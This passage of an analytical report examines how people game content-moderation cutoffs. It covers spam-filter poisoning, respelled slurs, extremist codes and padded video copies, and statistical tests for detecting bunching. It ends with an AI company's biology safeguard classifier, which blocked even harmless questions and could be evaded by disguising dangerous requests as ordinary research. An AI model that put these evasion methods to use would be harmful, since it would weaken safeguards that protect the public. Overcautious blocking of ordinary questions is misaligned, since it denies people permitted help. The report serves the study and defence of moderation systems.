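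In all these attacks the spammer changes the message, not the filter. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, call them exploratory attacks and distinguish them from causative attacks, which corrupt the data a filter learns from. In their example of a causative attack, a spammer who wants to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends a harmless message made of the same words in a different order. A filter that only counts words can't tell the two apart, so if it learns that the harmless message is legitimate, it will let the pitch through too. This lowers the pitch's score without changing its wording, so no cutoff is safe if senders can influence scores this way.

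Attackers can also use causative attacks to make the filter block legitimate mail. In one experiment discussed in Virus Bulletin, the poisoned filter became biased towards treating messages as spam, which increased false positives.

### Counting complaints

Gmail has a public cutoff for bulk senders based on the share of their messages that recipients report as spam, not on the wording of the messages. In February 2024, Google introduced rules requiring anyone who sent about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts to keep that share below 0.3%, and recommended staying below 0.1%. For 5,000 messages, these limits are 15 and 5 complaints. Google also lets senders look up their own rate, so they can compare it with the cutoff.

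Rewording an email reduces complaints only if recipients mind the new version less. The obvious ways to get the complaint rate below 0.3% are to write to people who asked for the mail and to let others unsubscribe easily, which is what Google wants. A sender could game the measure, for instance by adding recipients who never complain or by spreading its mail over several identities. But each method takes more work than editing a sentence, and the sender still has to avoid annoying the people it wants to reach.

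Replacing a content score with a complaint rate has drawbacks. Someone must receive a message before complaining about it, which is acceptable for an unwanted newsletter but much less so for a threat. A single message also has no meaningful complaint rate, so the method works only for senders with a history.

### Engagement near the line

Social media creators may have a reason to post content that falls just short of the cutoff. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, described this incentive in a November 2018 note, *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, which Facebook (2020) later sent to Dutch officials. He wrote that wherever the company drew the line on what it allowed, people engaged more on average with content as it got closer to that line, even when they said afterwards that they didn't like it. The pattern held for almost every category, including photos close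 to nudity and offensive posts that fell short of hate speech.

This changes the calculation in the worked example, where every post that passed was worth 10. Suppose instead that a video with a score of 0.69 earns its creator 10 and one with a score of 0.40 earns 4. The creator of the milder video can earn 6 more by making it more provocative, which is worthwhile if the change costs less than 6. If the cutoff were 0.60, the same creator would aim for 0.59. Zuckerberg also argued that moving the line would leave the incentive in place, and Facebook chose to show borderline posts to fewer people instead.

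His claim is about audiences, and the note doesn't show that creators noticed the pattern or changed their posts because of it. The note attributes the claim to Facebook's own research but gives no figures. Some people post close to the line because they hold extreme views, and would do so even without an audience. Posts near the line may also come from larger accounts or deal with more dramatic events, and either would increase engagement whatever the author intended.

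Newslaundry's *Of borderline content ignored by Facebook, 40% was problematic* summarises an Indian Express report on an internal Facebook memo of 15 April 2019. According to the memo, borderline content got ten times as many views as content that broke the rules. This comparison is hard to interpret because Facebook removes posts that break its rules when it finds them, so they have less time to collect views. If the memo was counting total views, there may also have been more borderline posts. The memo also said that borderline posts got more interaction than benign ones, which supports Zuckerberg's claim more directly, and it called for action against a "perverse incentive". Facebook evidently believed that creators were responding to the incentive, but it would have had to follow the same creators before and after the line moved to show this.

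### Respelled words and codes

Other users change an item so that the classifier fails to recognise it. One of the simplest methods is to respell a word. Spammers wrote "vi@gra" once filters had learned the usual spelling. Tarleton Gillespie, who studies content moderation, recalls in WIRED's *QAnon Is Trying to Trick Facebook's Meme-Reading AI* that people on file-sharing networks used to misspell Britney Spears's name to avoid record companies' lawyers. In such cases, people know or guess that a particular word attracts attention. A plain list of banned words has no score to tune, since a word is either on it or not.

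Mattheis and Kingdon (2023), in *Moderating manipulation*, describe how extremists hide their meaning in codes. White supremacists write 88 for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. When discussing the murder of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man attacked while jogging, they referred to him as "jogger". After three young Black players missed penalties in the Euro 2020 football final, people sent racist abuse in emoji that automated moderation failed to detect. A coded insult loses little of its effect if the target and the audience understand it.

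Codes are weaker evidence of gaming than they look, because extremists also use them to recognise each other and mark their territory, and would have reason to do so even without filters. Mattheis and Kingdon drew their examples from material they had collected for earlier projects, and looked for the kinds that stayed online and circulated widely. These examples show that some coded posts stay online, but can't show what share of them the platforms catch.

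Hashtags can also protect a post. Islamic State attached World Cup hashtags such as #Brazil2014 to its propaganda on Twitter, and supporters of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory about a secret group of child abusers in power, took over #SavetheChildren in 2020. They did this mainly to reach more people, but it also meant that strict enforcement would cause more false positives, because blocking the hashtag would also block posts from football fans or a children's charity.

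### Altered videos and distorted text

Platforms often recognise known videos by hashing, which reduces a file to a short string of characters that identifies it. After the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, people trying to spread the killer's livestream added about ten seconds of blank or unrelated footage to the start of their copies. Mattheis and Kingdon cite this as a way to trick the platforms' automatic removal systems.

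Each altered copy was as harmful as the original, so this was gaming in the report's sense of the word, but we can learn little about cutoffs from it. The uploaders knew that platforms were searching for this particular video, and they could see whether a copy stayed up. Some matching systems do have a cutoff for how similar two videos must be, but uploaders had no reason to look for the smallest change that would get past it, because adding ten seconds of padding took almost no effort.

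The best evidence that people changed what they posted because of a filter is the reaction to Facebook's announcement of Rosetta, a tool that reads the words in images and videos so that other systems can check them. After the company published details, the anonymous leader of QAnon linked to news articles about the tool, and followers began making memes with obscured fonts, warped text and backwards writing. They had learned that Facebook could read text in images, but had learned nothing about classifier scores. WIRED reports that conspiracy theorists had apparently not been trying to get around the tool before the announcement. This timing makes their motive much clearer than the motive for using number codes, which are older than the filters. Nobody knew whether the altered memes worked or how seriously their makers had tested them.

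### An audit of Twitch's moderation

None of these cases includes a success rate. The best recent figures come from researchers who tested a filter themselves. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) examined AutoMod, which moderates live chat on the streaming platform Twitch. The people who run a channel choose AutoMod's strictness on a short scale, but nobody sees a score. The researchers created channels that only they could view, set the discrimination filters to their strictest level, and sent more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets.

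| Comments | Hateful, blocked | Harmless, blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive comments from real users | 19% | 9% |
| Implicit hate from real users | 6% | 3% |
| Artificial examples of implicit hate | 7% | 2% |
| Examples written to fool hate speech classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| All four datasets | 22% | 16% |

On the examples written to fool classifiers, AutoMod did no better than random guessing. It blocked 41% of the hateful comments, more than in any other dataset, but it also blocked just as large a share of the harmless ones. An operator who looked only at the share of hateful comments blocked would have taken this for AutoMod's best result.

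Further tests suggest that AutoMod mainly looks for slurs. Shukla and colleagues took 110 hateful comments that AutoMod had allowed and replaced the names of groups with slurs for them. AutoMod then blocked every one. They also made small changes to 50 offensive phrases, such as adding spaces or punctuation or altering the spelling. AutoMod had blocked all the originals, but for some kinds of change it blocked only 4% of the altered phrases. It recognised a few very common slurs in every form except written backwards.

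AutoMod also blocked harmless uses of sensitive words that aren't slurs. The researchers picked 20 such words and phrases and generated sentences that used them in educational or supportive ways, which Twitch's guidelines allow. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Harmless users therefore also have a reason to respell words, just as the woman in the earlier example had a reason to summarise an abusive message instead of quoting it.

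Once AutoMod was on, stricter settings barely changed how much hate it caught, improving its performance by only about 1%. This would make sense if AutoMod mostly checked whether a comment contained a word it recognised, because few comments would then fall in the middle range where changing the cutoff matters. Such a platform would gain more from a better classifier than from a better cutoff. Shukla and colleagues found that several general-purpose language models, given only Twitch's guidelines and no examples, caught far more of the hate.

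In the audit, the researchers sent 0.43 messages per second to stay within Twitch's limits, which gives a rough idea of how long a search with test messages would take today. At that rate, the 25,000 messages that Lowd and Meek's spammer needed in one of the harder searches would take about 16 hours, and 261,000 would take a week. Twitch's filter is different from theirs, so a search there could need far more or far fewer messages. Twitch repeatedly banned the researchers' automated accounts, and they had to create 30 developer accounts to finish. The bans probably slowed them down more than the hidden scores did.

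### Who was aiming at a cutoff

Threshold gaming, strictly defined, means changing an item just enough to get under the cutoff. A user can do this if the cutoff is published and they can calculate scores, or if they can send enough test messages to find it. Someone who respells a word or pads a video is evading the classifier more generally, and may end up far below the cutoff without knowing where it is.

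| Case | What people knew | Was it threshold gaming? |
|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | The default cutoff and the weights | Possible, but the public weights don't show how often it happened |
| Simulated spammers in Dalvi and colleagues | The cutoff and the whole filter | Yes |
| Simulated spammers in Lowd and Meek | Only whether each test message passed | Yes, without knowing the number |
| Bulk senders to Gmail | The cutoff and their own complaint rate | Possible, though the easiest response is to annoy fewer people |
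| Borderline posts on Facebook | The published rules, but no number | Unknown, because the evidence is about audiences |
| Respelled words | That certain words attract attention | No, general evasion |
| Number codes and emoji | At most, that a filter exists and which words to avoid | No, general evasion mixed with signals to other extremists |
| Copies of the Christchurch video | That platforms were searching for the video | No, general evasion |
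| Distorted QAnon memes | That Facebook could read text in images | No, attempted evasion with unknown results |
| Altered phrases on Twitch | The strictness setting, but no scores | No, general evasion by researchers |

The only clear cases of threshold gaming in the table are simulations. This is weak evidence that real users seldom do it, because people who can't see scores can't tell a comment that scored 0.69 from any other permitted comment, whereas anyone can see warped text in a meme. The operator can see the scores but has little reason to publish what it finds.

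The two kinds of behaviour call for different responses. In the running example, the operator could catch a comment tuned to 0.69 by quietly lowering the cutoff to 0.60, at least until users learned of the change. But respelling an insult so that the classifier doesn't recognise it might lower a comment's score from 0.85 to 0.20. A cutoff low enough to catch that comment would also catch ordinary conversation, so the operator has to train the classifier to recognise the new spelling.

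## Finding out whether a cutoff is being gamed

Most users have to guess their scores, but the operator has a record of all of them. If people are tuning comments to stay below a cutoff of 0.70, the record will contain fewer comments than expected just above 0.70 and more than expected just below it. The operator can find this pattern by counting, but someone has to read the extra comments to find out whether they do any harm.

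### Counting and labelling

The operator should work in this order:

1. Plot the number of comments in narrow bands of score, or bins, on both sides of the cutoff, including the comments that the filter blocked. One bin should end exactly at the cutoff, because a bin from 0.69 to 0.71 would mix comments that passed with comments that didn't.
2. Estimate how many comments each bin would hold if nobody were gaming. The best guide is a period before users knew the cutoff, scored with the same version of the classifier.
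3. Subtract the estimate from the actual counts, to get the excess below the cutoff and the gap above it.
4. Draw a random sample of comments from just below the cutoff and have people label them by hand, without seeing the scores.

Suppose the platform has counts for two months with similar traffic, one before its cutoff became known and one after.

| Score | Comments before | Comments after | Change |
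|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.65 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 0 |
| 0.65 to 0.70 | 1,000 | 1,450 | +450 |
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 900 | 600 | −300 |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 800 | 650 | −150 |

The 450 extra comments below the cutoff match the 450 missing above it, so the simplest explanation is that 450 comments moved from above to below. A third of the comments in the first bin above the cutoff moved, but only about a fifth of those in the next bin, as we would expect if larger changes are harder to make. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because two counts of this size would normally differ by about 50. On a site with a hundredth of the traffic, the same behaviour would raise the count below the cutoff from 10 to 14 or 15, which nobody could distinguish from chance.

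In the fourth step, if 5% of the original 1,000 comments and 40% of the 450 arrivals are harmful, the bin now holds 50 + 180 = 230 harmful comments out of 1,450. Its harmful share has risen from 5% to about 16%.

In practice the operator doesn't know which comments are the arrivals, and has to estimate how many of them are harmful from a sample of the whole bin. If reviewers label 300 comments from the bin and find 48 harmful, or 16%, that implies about 230 harmful comments in the bin and 180 among the arrivals. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 20%, so the harmful share of the arrivals could be from 27% to 54%. Labelling 1,200 comments would halve that range.

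The excess just below the cutoff and the gap just above it often won't match. If the excess is larger, some comments may have come from lower scores, as would happen if creators made mild posts more provocative to gain attention. If the gap is larger, some people may have given up posting or changed their comments enough to score far below 0.70. Repeated attempts also distort the counts. Someone who submits drafts that score 0.78, 0.74 and 0.69 adds two comments above the cutoff and one below, which hides part of the gap. The operator should count such a series once, by its last version, and plot first drafts separately.

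### When there is no earlier period to compare

Many cutoffs are public from the first day, so there are no counts from before people knew about them. Economists have the same problem with taxes. Where the tax rate rises at a certain income, unusually many people report incomes right at that point, but nobody can observe what they would have reported under a flat rate. Researchers use bunching estimation to estimate that missing distribution. They fit a smooth curve to the counts in income bins, leaving out the bins close to the threshold, and extend the curve across those bins. The bunching is the excess of the observed counts over the curve near the threshold.

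The result depends on how many bins the analyst leaves out. In the example, gaming affected everything from 0.65 to 0.80. An analyst who left out only 0.65 to 0.75, and drew a straight line between the bins on either side, would expect 950 and 800 comments where the true figures were 1,000 and 900. The analyst would then calculate an excess of 500 and a gap of 200. A mismatch like this can suggest that the analyst should leave out a wider range.

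A density test checks only whether the number of items changes abruptly at the cutoff. McCrary (2007) introduced the standard version in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, which economists usually cite from its 2008 journal publication. He imagines a doctor who randomly assigns heart patients to two waiting rooms and plans to give everyone in room A a drug and everyone in room B a placebo. If some patients hear of the plan and change rooms, room A will be crowded.

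The test starts with a histogram with very narrow bins. It then fits a smooth line to the bins on each side separately, giving the most weight to those nearest the cutoff, and compares the heights at which the two lines reach it:

jump = ln(height just above the cutoff) − ln(height just below it)

Before the cutoff became known, both lines in the example would have reached 0.70 at a height of 950 comments per bin, so the jump would have been zero. Using the later counts for the two nearest bins gives a rough figure of ln(600 ÷ 1,450), or −0.88, which means that comments just above the cutoff are only about 41% as common as those just below. The standard error is

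√[4.8 ÷ (n × h) × (1 ÷ height above + 1 ÷ height below)]

where n is the number of items, h is the width of the range that each line uses, and the heights are shares of all items per unit of score. A wider range reduces the noise, but may smooth away a real spike. McCrary recommends trying several widths and looking at the plot, with an automatic rule as a guide.

He tried the test on two kinds of vote in the United States. In 16,917 elections to the House of Representatives, where nobody should be able to fix the exact margin, the estimated jump at the winning line was −0.06 (standard error 0.11). When the House votes on bills, members know each other's positions and can bargain. In 35,052 such votes, the estimated jump was 0.52 (standard error 0.08), and a bill was 2.6 times as likely to pass by one or two votes as to fail by one or two.

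A test may find no significant jump only because it has too little data. Fitzgerald (2024) reanalysed 45 of these tests with data from 36 economics publications, and in over 44% of the tests the data could not rule out an upward jump of 50%. A more informative approach is to decide in advance the smallest jump that would matter and check whether the confidence interval excludes it. The House elections do well by this standard, since their interval excludes any upward jump of more than about 16%.

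The test also assumes that people move items in only one direction. McCrary gives the example of teachers who fail some students who had narrowly passed, because summer school would help them, and pass an equal number who had narrowly failed. The counts on each side of the cutoff stay the same, so the test doesn't detect the manipulation.

### A poverty score in Colombia

The clearest measured case of people starting to game a cutoff after learning the formula comes from welfare, not moderation. In the 1990s Colombia gave poor families a score from 0 to 100, based on interviews about their housing, schooling, income and household. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Local governments conducted and processed the interviews. Sometime after July 1997, the national government showed local officials how to calculate the score.

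In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) used the scores of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003 to estimate how far the density of scores dropped at the cutoff of 47 each year. From 1994 to 1997, the estimate was never above 0.08 and never statistically significant. It was 0.87 in 1998 and had reached 1.68 by 2001.

The timing fits the release of the formula, but other things changed too. Many people had at first believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and were only gradually learning that they needed a low score. That would also have made low scores more valuable. Camacho and Conover checked three explanations that don't involve manipulation:

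- The formula might naturally produce more scores just under 47. They calculated the scores for all 16 billion or so possible combinations of answers and found no jump there.
- Colombia had a recession in 1999, which could have lowered scores. They applied the formula to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which didn't decide anyone's benefits, and those scores were smooth at 47.
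- Officials might have interviewed poorer areas later. The numbers of interviews in richer and poorer neighbourhoods stayed fairly constant apart from peaks around elections.

They also tested whether manipulation was more common where there was more to gain from it. In the six months before mayoral elections, the jump was larger in places where the previous election had been closer. They didn't find this relationship in other months. The finding rests on only 132 observations, but it supports their view that politicians were lowering scores to win votes. In most cases the recorded score matched the recorded answers, so whoever manipulated the scores had usually changed the answers and let the program calculate the result. They roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed.

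An operator can copy most of this design. It can replace the household surveys with classifier scores on text whose writers had nothing to gain from a low score, and replace the elections with topics or seasons in which passing is worth more than usual. Moderation data should be easier to interpret in one respect, since a platform may have the user's blocked draft, whereas nobody in Colombia had kept the honest answers.

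### Studies that depend on users not gaming the cutoff

Researchers can also use a cutoff to measure the effects of moderation, a method called regression discontinuity. With a cutoff of 0.7, a comment that scores 0.705 is much like one that scores 0.695, but the filter blocks only the first. If users whose comments scored just above the cutoff later behave differently from those whose comments scored just below, the block is the likely reason.

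Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, applied it to filters that highlight suspicious Wikipedia edits for volunteers to check. A classifier scores each edit, and three cutoffs determine whether the filters flag it as possibly, likely or very likely problematic. The study covered about 4 million edits from 2019 and 2020 in 17 languages, all scoring within 0.03 of a cutoff, and compared how often people undid edits just above and just below it. The strongest flag made an edit about 3 percentage points more likely to be undone. The weakest flag raised the likelihood by about 2.4 points in small language communities but had little effect in larger ones. Volunteers in small communities seem to check anything doubtful, while those in large ones concentrate on the worst edits.

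A larger study, *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023), used 412 million Facebook comments posted by American adults between June and August 2022. Cheng worked at Meta, Facebook's owner. Facebook automatically hid comments that its violence and incitement classifier scored above one cutoff. It deleted comments that scored above a higher cutoff and warned the users who posted them. Other systems and user reports could also cause or prevent a comment's removal, so crossing the higher cutoff made deletion more likely but not certain. The researchers therefore divided the jump in users' later behaviour at that cutoff by the jump in the probability of deletion.

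| Effect of deleting a comment | Average just below the cutoff | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Later comments hidden or deleted in the same thread | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| Later comments in the same thread | 27.7 | −13.2 |
| Author's comments hidden or deleted in the next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| Author's comments and posts in the next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |

The thread figures cover only threads with 20 or fewer comments before the deletion, and the author figures cover only people with no recent violation. Deletion had no clear effect in longer threads. After 28 days, the authors' rule-breaking was still lower, but there was no longer a detectable drop in how much they posted. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on anything measured. Since comments just below the deletion cutoff were usually hidden, the table compares deletion with hiding, not with leaving a comment alone.

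These results would be unreliable if users could control their comments' scores exactly. Suppose the most persistent abusers had learned to keep their comments just below the deletion cutoff. Users on that side would then break more rules the following week regardless of the filter, which would make deletion look more effective than it was. McCrary distinguishes complete control over a score from partial control, which usually doesn't harm the method. For example, if a user rewords an insult without seeing its score, chance determines whether it scores 0.69 or 0.71. *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting* (2024) recommends discontinuity designs when people can't fully control their position around the threshold, and bunching methods when they can.

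Horta Ribeiro and colleagues thought it implausible that Facebook users knew their scores, but tested for gaming anyway. They saw no jump in the number of comments at either cutoff, and McCrary's test found no statistically significant one. Users on the two sides had also behaved similarly before the comment in question. This is good evidence that exact tuning was not common among those users, although the paper gives no upper limit on the size of a jump that could have gone undetected. These checks also can't show whether people were evading the classifier in ways that put their comments well below both cutoffs.

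The Wikipedia case is less certain because the scoring service is public, so anyone can change an edit's features and see how its score changes. Wang and Zhu argue that few vandals would bother, since a volunteer may undo the edit anyway. They found no jump at the cutoffs in features such as an edit's length or its number of external links. A vandal who changed only the wording might leave those features the same, so counting the edits on each side of a cutoff would be a useful further check.

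### When the plot misleads

A plot can look normal while users are gaming the filter, and it can show a spike when they aren't.

| What happened | What the plot tends to show | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Users went further below the cutoff than they needed to | A low hump across several bins | The scores of blocked comments and of the same users' next versions |
| The classifier gives many ordinary comments the same score | A spike below the cutoff but no gap above | Comments from before anyone knew the cutoff, scored by the same version |
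| Users removed the harmful part | An excess and a gap, as with gaming | Labels for both the blocked and the revised versions |
| Users disguised comments so that they scored far below the cutoff | A gap above but little excess below | Labels for a random sample of all permitted comments, and a search for near-copies |

If the 450 comments in the example had spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.70, each of the four bins would have gained about 112. The bin just below the cutoff would have grown by 11% instead of 45%, and an operator could mistake that smaller rise for a busy month. The gap above the cutoff would remain, so it is often a better sign of gaming than the excess below. Comparing each blocked comment with the same user's next version is better still, since it shows how far users lower their scores.

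Spikes can occur without gaming, because some models give only a limited number of different scores and thousands of people may post the same stock phrase. These spikes stay where they are when the cutoff moves, whereas a spike caused by gaming should move with the cutoff once users learn of the change. The operator can also run the density test at 0.60 and 0.80, where crossing the score doesn't change how a comment is treated. If jumps are common there too, a jump at 0.70 is weak evidence of gaming.

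Compliance is harder to separate from gaming because the scores can be identical. In the example, 270 of the 450 arrivals are harmless, but the filter didn't necessarily improve them. Some may have been harmless all along, like the message from the woman who summarised abuse instead of quoting it. Reviewers can tell only by reading the earlier version. If people adapted before submitting anything, there is no earlier version, and the operator can only compare the bin's harmful share with what it was before.

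The most serious gap in these methods is that they can miss gaming that produces scores far below the cutoff. In one Colombian municipality, officials recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, and all of them scored 31. The cutoff was 47, so a density test there would not have detected them. Camacho and Conover found them by searching for families in the same place and month whose answers were almost identical. Nationwide, they identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, 97% of whom scored below 47.

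A similar search would find spam that many accounts had copied, but not an individual who respells an insult. To find respelled insults, reviewers have to label comments from the whole permitted range, most of which will be harmless. If 0.5% of the comments below 0.60 are harmful, reviewers will find about five in every 1,000 they label. The operator can use reviewers' time better by sampling more of the comments that users reported, or that an account posted soon after a block. It must then weight the results, because those comments are more likely to be harmful than the rest.

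### Testing a change of design

An operator who changes a design in response to gaming will want to know whether the change helped. Comparing the months before and after is risky because something else may have changed at the same time, as with the recession in Colombia. A control group that keeps the old design addresses this problem.

Suppose a platform gives a new design to 20 randomly chosen forums and leaves 20 others as they are. Reviewers label random samples from both groups, before and after the change.

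| Harmful comments let through per 10,000 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forums with the new design | 300 | 180 | −120 |
| Forums with the old design | 300 | 260 | −40 |

Harmful comments fell by 120 under the new design and by 40 where nothing had changed, so only a reduction of 80 should be attributed to the design. The samples should cover all permitted scores, because a design that led abusive users to disguise their comments more heavily would appear to have succeeded if reviewers looked only at comments just below the old cutoff. The platform should also measure how many harmless comments it blocks and how often their authors have to rewrite them.

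Random assignment should usually apply to whole forums, not to individual users or comments, because people share tricks and respond to what they see around them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that deleting a comment in a short thread also reduced rule-breaking by other people there, so if two users in one thread had different filters, one user's filter could affect the other's behavior and distort the comparison. But 40 forums provide only 40 independent units, no matter how many comments they contain, and the platform may need more forums to detect a modest improvement.

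Horta Ribeiro and colleagues give two reasons experiments on moderation are difficult. Leaving some users unmoderated exposes others to harm, and malicious users could exploit the random assignment. Keeping the old filter in the control group largely avoids the first problem. The second remains, because users who discover which forums have the weaker filter can move there. The operator should watch for accounts that switch forums during the test and check whether harmful comments have fallen across the whole platform or only moved to other forums.

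The test also has to last long enough for users to learn how to get past each design. In Colombia the jump nearly doubled between 1998 and 2001, so a study that stopped after the first year would have missed much of the eventual manipulation. Spammers will probably adapt much faster, but a design that looks good after two weeks may look good only because users aren't familiar with it yet. An operator that can't wait can pay experienced testers to try to get past both designs. This will show what determined users could do, but not how many users will try.

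## Safety margins and graded consequences

The simplest response to gaming is a stricter cutoff. In the running example, passing is worth 10 to an author and lowering a score costs 50 per unit, so nobody gains by lowering a score by more than 0.20. If the platform moves its cutoff from 0.70 to 0.50, the author of a comment that starts at 0.75 would have to spend 12.5 to pass, and so gives up. The filter then blocks everything that starts above 0.70, as the platform originally intended. But the author of a harmless comment that scores 0.60, which used to pass unchanged, must now spend 5 on rewording it or have it blocked.

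### When a stricter cutoff is worth it

In the earlier sample of 10,000 comments, 570 harmless comments and 50 harmful ones score between 0.50 and 0.70. If the commenters reword all of these to score below 0.50, the filter blocks the same comments that a 0.70 cutoff would block without gaming. The weighted error total, which gaming had raised to 2,020, returns to 690. If nobody rewords anything, the total is 1,010.

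| Share of authors within reach who reword | Error total with a cutoff of 0.70 | Error total with a cutoff of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 690 | 1,010 |
| 20% | 956 | 946 |
| 60% | 1,488 | 818 |
| 100% | 2,020 | 690 |

The two cutoffs perform equally well when about 19% of the authors within reach respond, or about 26% if only the harmful ones do. Few operators know exactly what share responds, but many could tell whether it is closer to 5% or 50%.

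These totals leave out harmless authors' effort. If everyone responds and the 570 harmless comments score 0.60 on average, their authors need 2,850 units of effort to get under 0.50, compared with 850 when the cutoff was 0.70. The platform counts a blocked author's loss of 10 as a penalty of 1, so it could also count every 10 units of effort as 1. That would add 285 to the total for the 0.50 cutoff and 85 to the total for the 0.70 cutoff, raising the break-even share only to about 22%.

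Milli and colleagues prove that the extra burden is unavoidable for a broad class of cost functions. If a cutoff is more accurate, once people respond, than the one that would be most accurate if nobody did, it also imposes a higher social burden. They note that this burden is an average that includes the effort passing would take for people who stay blocked because it is too much. If the 20 harmless comments above 0.90 score 0.95 on average, moving the cutoff from 0.70 to 0.50 raises the burden from about 0.12 to 0.62 per harmless comment.

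If 0.70 was the best cutoff before anyone responded, each cutoff between 0.50 and 0.70 is a different compromise between errors and burden. Below 0.50, both get worse. Most earlier research considered only the two ends of this range, and Milli and colleagues doubt that either end is right in practice. They give the example of an aid organisation that uses a classifier to find disaster victims. People in need may find it very hard to change the classifier's inputs, but if the organisation ignores gaming, supplies go to people who don't need them.

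They also suggest starting at the ordinary cutoff and tightening it gradually, because users need time to learn how to game a new classifier. An operator that can tolerate some early mistakes would avoid imposing a stricter cutoff on harmless users before there is much gaming to prevent.

### Who bears the burden

A stricter cutoff doesn't affect all harmless users equally. Suppose that rewording a comment takes a native speaker 50 units of effort per unit of score, and takes someone writing in a second language 100. Both write a harmless comment that scores 0.65, and each would gain 10 from getting it through. With a cutoff of 0.70, neither has to change anything. With a cutoff of 0.50, the native speaker can pass with 7.5 units of effort, but the other writer would need 15, which is more than they would gain, so their comment stays blocked.

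When two groups have the same mix of scores and differ only in their costs, Milli and colleagues show that

extra burden on the disadvantaged group = (ratio of the two groups' costs − 1) × burden on the other group

With a ratio of 2, one group bears twice the burden of the other. Its extra burden therefore equals the other group's total burden, and both amounts rise from 0.12 to 0.62 when the cutoff moves to 0.50.

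A group can also be at a disadvantage because its harmless members start with worse scores. Milli and colleagues imagine an employer whose classifier treats grammatical errors in a job application as a sign of carelessness. Non-native speakers make such errors for another reason, so careful ones look less careful than they are. Similarly, the audit of Twitch's AutoMod found that the filter blocked most educational and supportive sentences containing sensitive words. People who often discuss sensitive subjects will therefore start closer to any cutoff.

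Milli and colleagues tested this on 301,536 real American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A stricter cutoff increased the gap between the two groups' burdens under every cost the researchers assumed for raising a score by one point. The size of the gap depends on those costs, which nobody measured.

The stricter cutoff may hardly affect skilled abusers. Someone who can lower a score for 20 per unit has a reach of 0.50, and can bring any comment under a cutoff of 0.50. Blocking that person's comments that originally score above 0.70 would take a cutoff of 0.20, which would also block a great deal of ordinary conversation. The difference in skill is no larger than the one Björkegren and colleagues measured in Kenya. A margin wide enough for the average user can therefore burden clumsy, honest people while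 letting the most capable abusers through.

### Claude Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic chose an unusually wide safety margin when it released its AI model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere. It therefore launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A smaller AI model, the classifier, checks for biology requests and harmful answers. When it detects either, the system sends the request to a less capable Claude model, in what Anthropic calls a fallback.

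Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after the announcement, but the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards. The article describes the filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

The company intended the classifier to stop clearly harmful requests and dual-use ones, meaning those that could serve either good or bad purposes. Its safety margin is a further band of requests that are very likely harmless but that the classifier also stops. Anthropic gives two reasons why the boundary is hard to draw:

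- Legitimate work can look dangerous. Scientists grow live pathogens to make some vaccines, and they developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom.
- Dangerous work can look legitimate, because sophisticated attackers know how to present it as ordinary research.

The second reason is that attackers can game the classifier by disguising a request to lower its score. A boundary set well inside the harmless range still catches requests whose scores have fallen only part of the way into that range. Anthropic has not said how far it expects a disguise to lower a score, and outsiders would need to know that to judge whether the margin is wide enough.

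Treating missed harm as very serious justifies a wide margin, but only up to a point. If one missed harmful request were as bad as 10,000 false positives, the expected-cost rule would block anything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Even that wouldn't justify blocking "What is protein?", since the answer is in school textbooks. Anthropic defended its first classifier mainly by arguing that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, including for people who never ask about biology.

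Anthropic started with a strict cutoff and relaxed it later, whereas Milli and colleagues suggest starting at the ordinary cutoff and tightening it. The approaches differ because early mistakes do different amounts of harm. A platform can tolerate some spam while it learns how spammers respond, but a company worried about biological weapons can't learn from its misses in the same way.

### What the August revision showed

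In early August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It rewrote the classifier's list of rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data. The company says the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing.

Anthropic changed more than the cutoff. It says that the classifier had become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which would let it unblock many harmless requests without unblocking more dangerous ones. The theorem of Milli and colleagues appears to rule this out only because it assumes that people can switch effortlessly between versions of an item that are equally likely to be harmless. Under that assumption, a badly drawn boundary does little harm, because anyone it blocks by mistake can get around it. A student with a question about proteins can't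 do that when the classifier blocks nearly all biology, so a better classifier can spare that student real trouble.

The 85% figure comes from Anthropic, which has described it in two ways. In August, the company described it as a reduction in all biology-related fallbacks across its products. *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next version, described it as a reduction in fallbacks for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two reductions could differ considerably because the first also counts fallbacks for dual-use and harmful requests.

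Neither announcement gives the number of harmful requests that the old and new classifiers missed. Suppose the old one produced 1,000 fallbacks, 10 of them for harmful requests. An 85% cut leaves 150 fallbacks, which could include all 10 harmful requests or none. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but "generally" could cover a wide range of miss rates. Miss rates for both classifiers on the same set of disguised harmful requests would be more useful for judging the margin than the 85% figure.

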